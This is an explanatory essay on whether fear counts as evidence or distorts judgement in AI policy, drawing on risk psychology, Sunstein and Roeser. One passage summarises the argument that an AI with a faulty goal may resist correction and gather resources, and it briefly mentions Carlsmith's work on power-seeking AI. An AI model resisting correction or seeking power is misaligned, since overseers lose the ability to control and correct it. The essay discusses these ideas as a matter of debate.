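# Fear as a basis for AI policy: when worry is evidence and when it distorts judgement

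## What counts as a fear-based argument

A fear-based argument uses fear in place of evidence or reasoning. In disputes over artificial intelligence (AI), the phrase is usually an accusation. People who warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe often hear that they are wrong and merely frightened, and some reply that fear is the correct response. Governments have to decide how to respond to such warnings, as they did when nuclear power and genetically modified crops alarmed the public.

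In a typical exchange from September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned as a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on social media that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". A few days later, Emil Michael, chief technology officer of the US Defense Department, told a conference that it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop". He attributed Coxon's post to "fear of data centers, fear of change", according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026).

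Michael thinks that the free market, cooperation within the industry and talks with government can deal with AI's harms, and Coxon disagrees. But Michael also judged how much a frightened person's warning is worth, and he could be right or wrong about that whatever AI turns out to do. Even if Coxon and his readers are all afraid of change, the danger might still be real.

People can argue about the danger without bringing emotion into it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, had begun to warn that AI systems might destroy humanity. In 2024 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called this claim "very unlikely and speculative" because she did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) quotes her reply before reconstructing several popular objections premise by premise.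 Other people can examine Mitchell's reason and look for evidence against it. The objection "You are afraid of change" is much harder to check, and even if it were true, it would not settle any question about AI.

### Four jobs that fear can do

Suppose someone argues that governments should stop superintelligence (AI that far surpasses human abilities) because it is terrifying. This argument uses fear as a premise. A critic who calls it "just fear" means that the conclusion does not follow, since many terrifying things are harmless. The speaker can answer by explaining what the danger is and how it would arise.

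In *Why Fallacies Appear to be Better Arguments*, the philosopher Douglas Walton (2010) explains that fear-based arguments persuade people because they rely on a rule of thumb that if something is fearful, one should avoid whatever might lead to it. People use this shortcut in both sound and bad reasoning, so the bad reasoning looks familiar. Louise Cummings, who studied how scientists investigated mad cow disease in Britain, views such shortcuts more favourably and argues that some textbook fallacies help inquiry when little is known.

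Few people state this premise outright. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk from AI "scary as hell", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. He may have offered his fear as a reason, or he may only have meant that the risk is large. Speakers often leave premises unstated. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about the effects of AI. Of 1,943 conclusions, 76% rested on at least one unstated premise, and speakers left value judgements unstated more often than any other kind of premise. A critic who assumes that the missing premise is fear may be wrong, and would do better to ask the speaker what it is.

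Fear can also serve as testimony: "The people who build these systems are afraid of them, so the rest of us have some reason to think the systems are dangerous." Airline passengers reason this way when they study a flight attendant's face during turbulence, because the attendant knows what normal turbulence feels like. Coxon made this kind of appeal when he wrote that he hears senior researchers "express fear privately" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026). Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

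A critic who dismisses testimony as "just fear" is claiming that the witness is unreliable, and needs grounds for that claim. One might be that AI companies attract people who were already worried, or that skill at building a system gives no skill at predicting its effects on the world. The testimony also has more ordinary limits. Marks gave an impression rather than a survey, and Coxon's evidence is hearsay because he reported feelings that other people had shown him. These points limit how much weight a listener should give the testimony, but it still counts as evidence.

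A campaigner who makes a film about an AI-designed plague so that viewers will write to their legislators is using fear to persuade. Here, calling the argument fear-based is a complaint about conduct, that the campaigner is manipulating people. A leaked memo attributed to Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, described Anthropic's story about AI as "built on fear, restriction" and the idea that a small elite should control the technology, according to Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’*. An essay in New Humanist describes a gentler use of fear, in which AI pessimists go on podcasts and debate shows to make risks that sound like science fiction feel tangible.

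When a frightening message is true, a complaint that it is manipulative can still be fair, though it can also be unfair. Governments, for example, print pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets to frighten smokers, and smoking does cause lung disease. Walton's *Scare Tactics* (2000), a book-length study of fear and threat appeals, treats some of them as quite reasonable and others as highly suspicious, which seems the only sensible starting point.

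In the remaining case, a critic alleges that fear is the cause of a belief that its holder defends on other grounds. For example, a critic might say, "Safety researchers talk about goals and control, but they believe in catastrophe because they are anxious people who work with other anxious people." Michael's talk of a doom loop comes closest to this. A critic who argues this way is explaining the belief and has not yet answered it. Anxious people can have good arguments, and if the arguments are bad, a critic can show that directly. The explanation has some force when a person offers no argument and asks only for trust, because the listener can then judge the belief only by how the person came to hold it.

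Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, offers such an explanation in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He guesses that a Silicon Valley "technological salvation ideology" explains why Anthropic and OpenAI are so keen on autonomous AI agents. He also warns about agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safety checks. That warning doesn't depend on his guess about ideology being right.

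Much of the disagreement over extinction risk from AI seems open to argument. Koçak and colleagues found that about 40% of the root disagreements between optimists and pessimists concerned causes, 26% concerned forecasts and 11% concerned values. The podcast's guests are mostly experts or close to it, so the pattern may not hold for the public. The study also doesn't rule out that fear influenced some guests, since it covers only the reasons they gave. But a critic who addresses only the speaker's emotions leaves those reasons unanswered.

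### The feeling, the estimate and the model

People often use "fear", "worry", "anxiety" and "dread" interchangeably. Fear here means an emotional response to a particular thing that a person takes to be dangerous, usually with an urge to escape or fight back. Worry is repeated thought about something bad that might happen. It can be calm, and a person may worry about a pension for years without a racing pulse. Anxiety is unease with a vague object or none. Dread is strong, intuitive fear of a hazard that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic and imposed on them. Psychologists measure it as one of the dimensions along which people rate hazards.

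An estimate differs from all of these. It is a judgement of how likely something is, and people can hold one calmly or in terror. The best-known estimate in AI circles is p(doom), the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, puts the probability of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a figure like that can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside take the same figure as a safety alarm, because almost nobody would board a plane with those odds of crashing.

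A numerical estimate can also rest mostly on feeling. Hinton has put the risk at between 10% and 20%, yet he told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" and reporting a gut feeling. The spread of estimates supports him. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports his range alongside safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% and AI scientist Yann LeCun's view that such a catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Stating a number does at least let people see how much they disagree.

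An explicit risk model asks for more. It is a written account of how harm would come about, step by step, with each step open to challenge and, where possible, given a probability and a severity. Take an earth dam above a town, with invented figures. The hazard is the water behind the dam. The pathway starts with a flood too large for the spillway, the channel that lets surplus water out. Water then runs over the top and cuts through the earth, and the lake pours into the town before people can leave. Say that a flood of that size has a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving in any year, that the dam gives way in one such flood out of ten, and that the warning comes too late half the time. The probability of the whole sequence is

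1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 1/20,000 per year.

The severity is the number of people who would die, say 400, so the expected toll is 400/20,000, or 0.02 deaths a year. But the town would almost certainly see no deaths for generations and might then lose 400 people in a night, a pattern the average doesn't show. This is one reason to consider probability and severity separately as well as multiplying them.

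That account doesn't mention anyone's feelings. A hydrologist can dispute the flood figure, and an engineer can dispute the strength of the dam. A wider spillway would lower the first number, and sirens would lower the last. A frightened resident and a calm engineer may agree on every line of it. They may also both be wrong, for instance because the model leaves out earthquakes.

People can treat AI in the same way, though with far less data. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a research group, suggests that a superintelligent system could trick a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, who teaches machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University and has a doctorate in microbiology, disputes the claim about making the virus. He says that sequence, temperature and order all matter, and that one piece out of place ruins the result. The strength of his objection doesn't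 depend on how afraid Larsen is. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reports both men's views, along with a demand from Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute that predictions of doom be falsifiable, meaning that evidence could in principle prove them wrong.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that anyone could list every pathway. He told the news agency AFP, in a story that Prothom Alo ran as *Doomsday tech*, that chimpanzees probably could not give all the right answers about how humans might wipe them out. He has a fair point that a catastrophe could surprise us, but nobody can check a model that includes the step "by some means we cannot foresee". Some writers try to avoid this problem by modelling the conditions for a catastrophe and leaving its final mechanism open, as the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith does for AI systems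 that seek power.

### What people fear from AI, and what they want done

Specialists write most about loss of human control. As Swoboda and colleagues explain the argument, it is hard to tell a system exactly what people want. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and gathers resources, so one with a faulty goal may resist correction, and a much more capable one may succeed. A separate fear is that people will deliberately misuse AI, which could happen even if AI systems stay under human control. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers used AI built to design medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. Others fear social upheaval, above all from lost jobs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could eliminate nearly half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

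Some of the proposed remedies are much more burdensome than others. Disclosure rules would make companies publish what they know about the dangers of their systems. Testing would let outsiders probe a system before its release. Some people want a slowdown. In July 2026, roughly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter urging the US government to build tools for pacing automated AI development. Others want a halt. A bill in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would pause advanced AI development until safety rules are in place.

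A person's opinion of fear doesn't reliably predict which of these they will support. Three months before he spoke of a doom loop, Michael recommended that companies let the federal government spend 30 days examining models that could serve as weapons, according to Military Times' *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026). In an interview with AFP, Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, called percentage predictions of doom "absolutely unscientific" but also urged governments to regulate. Newport doubts that today's kind of AI agent can become superintelligent, but he still wants companies to stop building the most hazardous ones.

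People take four main positions on the role of fear in policy. Some hold that fear distorts judgement and should not guide policy. They argue that frightened people focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is, and the essayist in New Humanist warns that frightened democracies resort to emergency powers. Others answer that fear can be informative, since people sometimes sense a danger or a wrong before they can explain it. Many who worry about AI would rather not defend fear, and say that their case rests on explicit models that would be just as strong if everyone who held them felt calm. Some critics ask instead who gains from the alarm, and argue that it serves companies that want investment or favourable rules.

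## The view that fear distorts judgement and should not guide policy

People who want to keep fear out of policy usually accept that it is useful when there is no time to think, as when someone jumps back from a snake. They object to its influence on slower decisions, such as whether to license a reactor or restrict an AI system, where officials have time to ask how likely a harm is and what preventing it would cost. They argue that frightened people answer both questions badly, and they can cite about fifty years of psychology in support.

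### Dread and the affect heuristic

In the 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues began asking people to rate the risk of many hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power. Experts' ratings roughly followed how many deaths each hazard caused a year. Lay people's ratings followed dread and unfamiliarity more closely. A hazard is unfamiliar when it is new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to do harm. In one comparison, college students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth.

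*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) states that qualities such as dread and novelty have little to do with possible outcomes and their probabilities. That goes slightly too far, because dread includes catastrophic potential, which is a fact about outcomes. But being new doesn't make a hazard deadlier. An AI catastrophe would rate high on nearly all of these qualities, so people who hold this view expect the public to dread AI whether or not it is dangerous.

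Feelings also seem to affect how people judge benefits. Risk and benefit probably tend to rise together, because people put up with a dangerous activity only if they get something out of it. Yet the riskier people think an activity is, the less beneficial they usually think it is. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, explain this with the affect heuristic, the habit of judging how risky or beneficial something is by how good or bad it feels. Someone who dislikes pesticides uses that dislike to judge both, and so rates their risk as high and their benefit as low.

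If that is right, we would expect people to rely on the feeling more when they are rushed. Finucane and colleagues had 54 psychology students rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants. About half could take as long as they liked, and the rest had roughly five seconds per rating. For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation across students between perceived risk and perceived benefit, where −1 is a perfectly opposite relationship and 0 is none. The average was −0.12 without time pressure and −0.37 with it. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation was 0.07 without time pressure and −0.71 with it. When the researchers calculated the correlation within each student's own ratings instead, the gap was smaller (−0.33 without time pressure and −0.45 with it) and could more easily have been due to chance.

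In another experiment, they gave people information about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology. People who read about the benefits of nuclear power, for example, tended to lower their estimate of its risks. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. They mostly found the same pattern, but reading that a technology had low benefits didn't make people think it riskier. They point out that the experiment doesn't show that feelings cause the pattern. Readers might infer the risks from the benefits, perhaps by assuming that engineers take more care over a technology that everyone needs.

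Loewenstein and colleagues make a bolder claim, that when feelings conflict with reasoning, the feelings often control behaviour. People with phobias often know they have little to fear. Many people are frightened of plane crashes, which they know are very unlikely, but feel almost no fear of car accidents. Fear responds to how vivid and immediate a danger is, and vividness doesn't make a danger more probable. Loewenstein and colleagues grant that feelings and reasoning usually work together, and that people whose brain damage blocks bodily feelings make worse decisions about risk.

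### What people pay to avoid a shock

Probability neglect means reacting to how bad an outcome would be while ignoring how likely it is. The clearest demonstration comes from an experiment in Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked people to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of a brief, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid it. Some were told the chance was 1%, and others 99%. Other groups answered the same question about losing $20.

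| What people wanted to avoid | Typical payment at a 1% chance | Typical payment at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The payments to avoid losing money are roughly sensible, since a 1% chance of losing $20 costs 20 cents on average and a 99% chance costs $19.80. For the shock, the probability rose 99-fold but the payment rose by less than half. Someone who would pay $10 to avoid a nearly certain shock ought to pay about 10 cents to avoid a 1% chance of one. Or, if $7 is the right price for avoiding a 1% chance, avoiding the nearly certain shock should be worth almost $700. The experiment shows that the two prices are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. People who cite it against fear usually assume that the frightened person overpays to avoid the small risk, but the same person may also pay too little to avoid the large one.

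Two later experiments found the same insensitivity to probability. In one, reported in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011), people who had read a vivid description of cancer from arsenic in drinking water would pay about the same to remove the risk even when it was ten times larger. In the other, people wanted the same price to accept a shock whether its chance was 1% or it was certain.

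In a companion experiment about pleasant outcomes, Rottenstreich and Hsee found that people preferred cash to an emotionally exciting prize when they were sure to get whichever they chose, but preferred the exciting prize when the chance was small. A large group of laboratories repeated this experiment in 2018 and found a small effect in the opposite direction, according to FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. The laboratories didn't repeat the shock experiment, so their finding doesn't directly contradict the result about fear. But that result should still get somewhat less weight than its fame suggests, especially since nobody in the experiment faced a real shock or paid real money.

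### The roads after September 11

People often cite road deaths as evidence that fear does damage. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, estimated that 1,595 Americans died on the road in the year after the attacks of September 11, 2001 because they were trying to avoid the risk of flying.

He began with the fall in air travel, which in October 2001 was 20% below its level a year earlier. Meanwhile, people drove more. In the first eight months of 2001, traffic on rural interstate highways, where Americans do much of their long-distance driving, was 1% higher than the year before. In the last three months it was 5.2% higher, and the increase disappeared about a year after the attacks. Gigerenzer then compared the fatal crashes in each month with the average for the same month in 1996–2000. He raised that baseline by nine crashes a month, because 2001 had been running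 slightly above average before September. Between October 2001 and September 2002 there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than the baseline. Each fatal crash killed 1.06 people on average, so

1,505 × 1.06 ≈ 1,595 deaths,

or about six times the 256 people who died aboard the four hijacked planes.

Nobody can count the people who drove because they were afraid, so the figure depends on the baseline and on the assumption that fear explains the excess. A different baseline gives about 1,000 extra deaths for the last three months of 2001, roughly three times Gigerenzer's number for those months. New security checks also made flying slower, which must have led some people who were not afraid to drive instead. Deonandan and Backwell (2011), in *Driving deaths and injuries post-9/11*, examined the 20 days after the attacks and found no appreciable change in the rate of road deaths, though minor injuries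 rose. This doesn't refute Gigerenzer, whose count starts in October, but it weakens his explanation a little, because people were presumably most afraid in September.

Gigerenzer himself contrasts the American response with Spain's after March 2004, when bombers killed about 200 people on commuter trains in Madrid. Spaniards avoided trains for about two months but didn't drive more, and road deaths fell. Fear changed what people did in both countries, but it seems to have caused many extra deaths only in the United States, where people avoided one danger by exposing themselves to a larger one.

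### Sunstein's argument in "Laws of Fear"

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein built a theory of regulation on that problem. In Sunstein (2005), in *Laws of Fear*, the target is the precautionary principle, which he takes to mean that regulators should guard against a possible harm even if they don't know that it will happen or exactly what would cause it. The argument has five steps:

1. Every option carries risks, including the cautious one. A government that bans the pesticide DDT protects birds, but it may also let malaria spread.
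2. A rule against taking any unproven risk therefore forbids the ban and also forbids leaving DDT on sale. Taken seriously, it gives no direction at all.
3. People think that it gives direction because they are looking at only one of the risks, usually the one that frightens them.
4. Which risk frightens them depends heavily on vivid images and on what their neighbours are worried about. That helps explain why different societies focus on very different dangers.
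5. Officials should therefore consider the risks on every side, ask how likely each one is, and compare the costs and benefits of the options.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a ban would prevent 10 deaths from poisoning and cause 50 from malaria. A voter who has seen a film about poisoned children will think of the 10, but would probably oppose the ban after seeing an equally good film about malaria. Sunstein wants a procedure that gives the same answer whichever film people have seen.

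Step 2 works only against a strong form of the precautionary principle. Someone who says only that lack of proof is no reason to delay protective measures can agree that those measures have downsides and should be weighed like anything else. Sunstein also makes an exception for the most serious risks, with a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle". His procedure also needs probabilities. When officials have none, they must guess, and the fear he wanted to keep out can influence their guesses.

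In *The Laws of Fear*, an essay on Slovic's work, Sunstein (2001) concludes that sensible policy will follow statistical evidence and "not ordinary people". In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) calls for institutions that can restrain policies based on ungrounded fears. His examples include the public responses to abandoned waste dumps and to Alar, a pesticide used on apples. He also thinks a government can use people's sensitivity to vivid dangers to draw attention to risks that deserve it. Sunstein and Zeckhauser add that legislators neglect probabilities too, partly because they are human and partly because they answer to a frightened public. The philosopher Sabine Roeser objects that a purely statistical procedure excludes moral insight that emotions can provide.

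### Technopanic and AI

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had applied similar ideas to information technology by 2013. He warned of threat inflation, which means making a threat seem larger or more urgent than a disinterested analysis would justify. He also warned of technopanics, which he defines as intense responses by the public, politicians or academics to a new medium or technology. An intense response can be justified, so a critic who uses the term still has to show that the alarm is out of proportion.

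In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) try to show this for AI. In their account, early news stories about ChatGPT and image generators dealt with copyright and cheating by students. In February 2023 the journalist Kevin Roose published an unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and by June Time magazine had "The End of Humanity" on its cover. They quote Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. They fear that such talk will lead lawmakers to adopt rules that prevent useful inventions, and that talk of extinction distracts from other risks. They also say that AI can pose real threats and that many of its critics argue calmly.

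Weiss-Blatt and colleagues list signs of panic, including quasi-religious language, references to films such as *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping regulation, and silence about trade-offs. Silence about trade-offs is a real fault, and the one Sunstein describes. But anybody who has concluded, calmly or not, that AI might kill everyone will want sweeping regulation, so treating that demand as a sign of panic assumes that the conclusion is wrong. One of their examples of extreme rhetoric is a passage by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who argues that competition among AI systems would favour selfish ones, as evolution tends to do among animals. This is a causal claim that a biologist or an economist could dispute.

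In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, citing failed predictions of famine and overpopulation. He asks why people warn about AI, not whether they are right, "since they are not". He suggests the reasons are decades of films about nuclear war, a loss of faith in democratic government, and the large audiences that scary stories attract. All of that could be true and the warnings could still be correct. A record of false alarms is a reason to be sceptical of the next warning, but Lewis himself treats nuclear war as a real existential risk, so even on his account people have sometimes been right to fear a technology.

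Lewis makes a stronger case when he worries that exaggerated fear will produce laws that stifle economies and harm poor people more than elites. Kevin Frazier, an AI and law fellow at the University of Texas, gives some examples in The Fulcrum's *Fear of AI Makes for Bad Policy*. He blames fear for America's lag in nuclear energy and for local opposition to self-driving cars, at a time when human drivers are responsible for about 120 deaths a day. He also thinks state bans on AI therapy tools could deny children something that would improve their health. Frazier still supports scrutiny, and wants lawmakers to look at how the tools perform. His own example needs the same check, because the 120 deaths are an argument for self-driving cars only if the cars would prevent a good share of them.

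In January 2026 the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson published *Law Proofing the Future*, a longer defence of restraint. It describes a cycle, repeated from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people greet a new technology with wonder, then fear it, then pass laws to restrict it. Dickinson would leave most problems to the existing law of fraud, contract and personal injury, which judges can extend case by case. He argues that new rules tend to protect large companies. When Mississippi required social media platforms to verify their users' ages, Bluesky, a small competitor, stopped operating in the state.

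Much of Dickinson's argument would hold even if nobody were afraid, because calm legislators also have trouble predicting where a technology is going and hear most from the best-organised companies. His case is therefore stronger than one that rests on psychology alone. It is much less convincing for the largest risks, because courts mostly compensate people after an injury, which does not help if nobody is left to sue.

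### From quick judgements to worked-out arguments

None of the experiments tested anyone who had spent months on an argument about AI. Finucane and colleagues studied students rating one hazard after another, and the effect was strongest in those who had only five seconds for each rating. If anything, this suggests that people rely less on feelings when they have time to think. The effect may therefore be weaker in someone who has written down each step of a possible catastrophe and published it for hostile readers.

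Fear could still distort an argument by leading its author to leave out a step at which things could go well, or to stop looking for objections too early. The danger is greatest when the author has to estimate a probability without data. The research on gut feelings clearly applies to guesses like Hinton's. But readers can find a missing step or an unsupported number by examining the argument.

The research does give a good reason to discount the public's dread of AI as evidence. In terms of probability, Bayes' rule says that

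odds of danger after seeing the fear = odds before × (chance of such fear if AI is dangerous ÷ chance of such fear if AI is safe).

If people would dread a new, powerful and poorly understood technology just as much whether or not it was dangerous, their fear neither raises nor lowers the odds that AI is dangerous. A critic who shows that people would be afraid anyway has shown that their fear is uninformative, but has given no reason to think that AI is safe.

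The affect heuristic also applies to optimists, because people who like a technology tend to see its risks as low. An investor or engineer who is enthusiastic about AI is as prone to this error as a nervous voter, and probably has more influence over what companies build. So a government that took the psychology seriously would have to discount enthusiasm as well as fear.

### Are fears mistakes or values?

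In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein treats a fear as a sort of estimate, which can be accurate or inaccurate. Dan Kahan, Paul Slovic (whose research Sunstein had relied on), Donald Braman and John Gastil rejected this in a review of the book. They argue that people's fears express their cultural values. Someone who cares a great deal about equality may see nuclear power as dangerous partly because they associate it with big business and concentrated power, while someone who admires private enterprise may see little to worry about.

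Huang's *Diverse Conceptions of Emotions in Risk Regulation* summarises how Kahan later developed the idea. A "rational weigher" calculates expected costs and benefits without emotion. An "irrational weigher" uses emotion as a crude shortcut. A "cultural evaluator" uses emotion to grasp what a risk means in the light of their values. Kahan thinks the experiments rule out the rational weigher but fit both of the others. If that is right, the findings about dread and affect can't by themselves show that fear is a mistake.

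The disagreement affects who should decide how to regulate risk. If emotions are mistakes, independent expert agencies should decide, and officials might do well to steer public attention away from very unlikely dangers. If emotions express values, experts who decide alone will miss something citizens care about, so officials need to deliberate with the public. Huang doubts that either model fits every emotion, person and situation, which seems right, since a fear of flying and a fear of living under surveillance probably work differently.

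Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replies that cultural cognition is itself a product of bounded rationality, meaning the limits on what people can know and work out. People pick up factual beliefs from those around them and let moral and political commitments influence those beliefs, even though whether a reactor will leak doesn't depend on anyone's politics. He concludes that democracies should respond to people's values but not to their errors.

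That is a good answer when the dispute is about leaks, but it is harder to apply when one fear contains both a prediction and an objection. Suppose a voter fears AI because she thinks a few companies will end up running everything. She is predicting that the companies will gain a great deal of power, and she also believes that no company should have it. Under Sunstein's rule, officials should check her prediction and respect her objection. But they first have to ask her what she means, and an agency that counts only expected deaths won't learn that.

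## The view that fear can carry information

People who defend fear as a source of information often compare it to eyesight, which is sometimes wrong but which we still rely on. They argue that a frightened person may likewise have noticed a real danger, or a real wrong, before being able to describe it. They accept that fear often misleads people, but don't think officials should therefore ignore it. Their argument is good when applied to whether a risk is acceptable but much weaker when applied to how likely a harm is, and disputes about AI involve both questions.

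### When fear fits its object

Fear is fitting when its object is dangerous and the fear is in proportion to the danger. It is fitting to be very afraid of an escaped tiger, but not of a harmless spider. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Rational Sentimentalism*, a book by the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, explains that something is fearsome if it merits fear, which is different from causing fear. Many people are afraid of harmless spiders, so a poll showing that most people fear AI doesn't show that AI is fearsome.

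How dangerous something is depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. So if fear explains why people in the electric-shock experiment largely ignored the odds, their fear must have been out of proportion to the small chance of a shock, the large chance, or both.

"You should be afraid" can mean that fear is fitting, that it is useful, or that a good person would feel it. Ferguson (2025) separates these meanings in *Toward a "strong" normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*. A scuba diver in trouble may have good reason to be afraid, but panicking makes her less likely to reach the surface safely. Critics who say that fear of AI leads to bad laws are making a point about usefulness, and they could be right even if AI is very dangerous. A campaigner who says that fear will make legislators act is also talking about usefulness, and hasn't shown that the fear is fitting.

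A fear can fit a real danger and still be poor evidence of it. A man might refuse to take a lift because of a bad dream, on a day when the cable happens to be frayed. His fear fits the danger only by luck, so it gives nobody else a reason to inspect the lift. Other people could learn about the cable from his fear only if he would probably have been less afraid had the cable been sound. Public dread of AI may fail the same test, because people might be just as afraid if AI were safe.

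### Fear as a reason and fear as a clue

Suppose people who live beside a chemical plant lie awake worrying about a leak. Their lost sleep is a harm in itself, so the company has a reason to address their fear, for example by opening its safety records, even if the plant is perfectly safe.

Now suppose that one resident is afraid because of a faint smell she can't place, and that the smell comes from a cracked valve. The valve was a reason to shut the plant whether or not anyone was afraid. Her fear only helped people find it. Once an engineer has seen the crack, nobody needs to mention her fear. If the engineer looks carefully and finds nothing, the resident's fear should count for less, although engineers do miss things.

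People who want governments to restrict AI because it is frightening usually mean that their fear is a sign of danger, so it is fair to ask them what they noticed.

Some philosophers doubt that fear can even be a clue to danger. According to the reactive theory, a person first recognises, without emotion, that a tiger is dangerous, and then fears it for that reason. Fear might help her run, but she would have known about the danger without it. In *Reasons for Fear*, Díaz and Tappolet reply that this happens only some of the time. A person may see that a tiger is about to attack, and her fear may be how she first becomes aware that she is in danger. Much of their evidence comes from how people talk. For instance, English speakers say they are "afraid of" a tiger much as they say they are "aware of" one. Grammar is weak evidence about how minds work, but Díaz and Tappolet use it largely because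 their opponents had relied on it.

If this view is right, a frightened person might have noticed a real danger even if she cannot explain why it is dangerous. She should at least be able to say what she was looking at when she became afraid, so an official would do better to start by asking her that than by asking for proof.

### What a count of expected deaths leaves out

Sabine Roeser, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, has developed this view most fully for risky technologies. In an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, she describes the moral aspects of risk that people notice through different emotions. People feel indignation when someone exposes them to a risk against their will. They notice through sympathy and compassion that some groups bear the risks while others enjoy the benefits. Fear can express concern about unforeseen consequences. She thinks enthusiasm can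 also alert people to real benefits, so her theory isn't hostile to technology.

Suppose that each of two power plants will cause 10 deaths over its lifetime. At one plant, the people at risk are well-paid workers who know the danger and chose the job. At the other, they are villagers downwind who were never asked and get none of the electricity. A regulator who counts only expected deaths will rate the plants equally bad. Most people would be angrier about the second, and Roeser thinks they would be right, because consent and fairness affect whether a risk is acceptable.

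A calm official could also notice this by using a checklist that covers who agreed to the risk and who benefits from it. Roeser doesn't deny this, but she thinks people learn what belongs on such a list largely from emotional experience. She also interprets Paul Slovic's research on dread differently than he does. He treats feelings about risk as useful shortcuts that analysis should correct, whereas she thinks they often contain moral judgements that the analysis left out.

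Roeser criticises both "technocratic" governments, which ignore the public's emotions and follow the experts' numbers, and "populist" ones, which treat those emotions as decisive. Her example of a populist response is Germany, which decided immediately after the 2011 Fukushima accident to end its nuclear energy programme, without a public debate. She wants officials to begin with people's emotions and then examine them. In *Emotions should be in the heart of complex political debates*, she suggests asking citizens to imagine themselves as other people affected by a decision, and as the policymaker who has to make it.

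In *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions*, Roeser (2020) lists three capacities that people need for moral knowledge: empirical knowledge to get the facts right, logic to reason consistently, and emotions to grasp what matters morally. All three can go wrong, and each needs its own kind of check. The chance that a reactor will melt down is a matter of fact, so on her account people have to find it out empirically and can't infer it from a feeling. The villagers' anger is a good reason to think that 10 deaths would be unjust, but no reason to think that there would be 1,000.

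Picturing a disaster vividly can prompt people to check a risk estimate, but it doesn't make the disaster more likely. Before Fukushima, according to Roeser, experts had proposed higher barriers against the sea, but a tsunami with such high waves was deemed unlikely. She attributes this to a lack of imagination. Somebody who had pictured the wave might have looked harder at the estimate, but they would still have needed evidence about how often such waves come. Anger can prompt a similar check. If the people who will profit from a plant also estimated its risks, local villagers have a reason to ask for a second opinion, though they don't yet know whether the true figure is higher.

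### The objections to Roeser

In 2020, the journal *Science and Engineering Ethics* published a symposium on Roeser's book about moral emotions and risk. One commentator, Madeleine Hayenhjelm, accepts that emotions can help people judge a concrete situation in front of them. She is much less sure that they help with risks, which usually concern distant or abstract harms. In such cases people respond to a description, so whoever writes it influences what they feel.

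Roeser replies that people also have emotions when they think about complex and faraway situations, and that reasoning becomes less reliable in hard cases too. She adds that someone who considers a harm only in the abstract may not understand what it means to the people who suffer it. This is a good defence of emotion as a way to understand a harm, but it doesn't solve the problem that emotions depend on how a situation is described. Nobody has yet lived through an AI catastrophe, so people can react only to descriptions of one. People who have just read about an AI-designed plague will probably feel differently about AI from people who have just read about an AI-designed cancer drug.

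Hayenhjelm also objects that Roeser offers no criterion for telling when an emotion is right. Roeser answers that there are moral truths but people have only fallible ways of finding them, so they should compare their views with others'. She warns that agreement can be more misleading than disagreement, because a group that agrees may not notice its shared mistakes. That warning applies to AI laboratories, where colleagues who talk every day may all be uneasy for the same reason. If so, the unease of ten colleagues is much weaker evidence than that of ten people who became uneasy independently.

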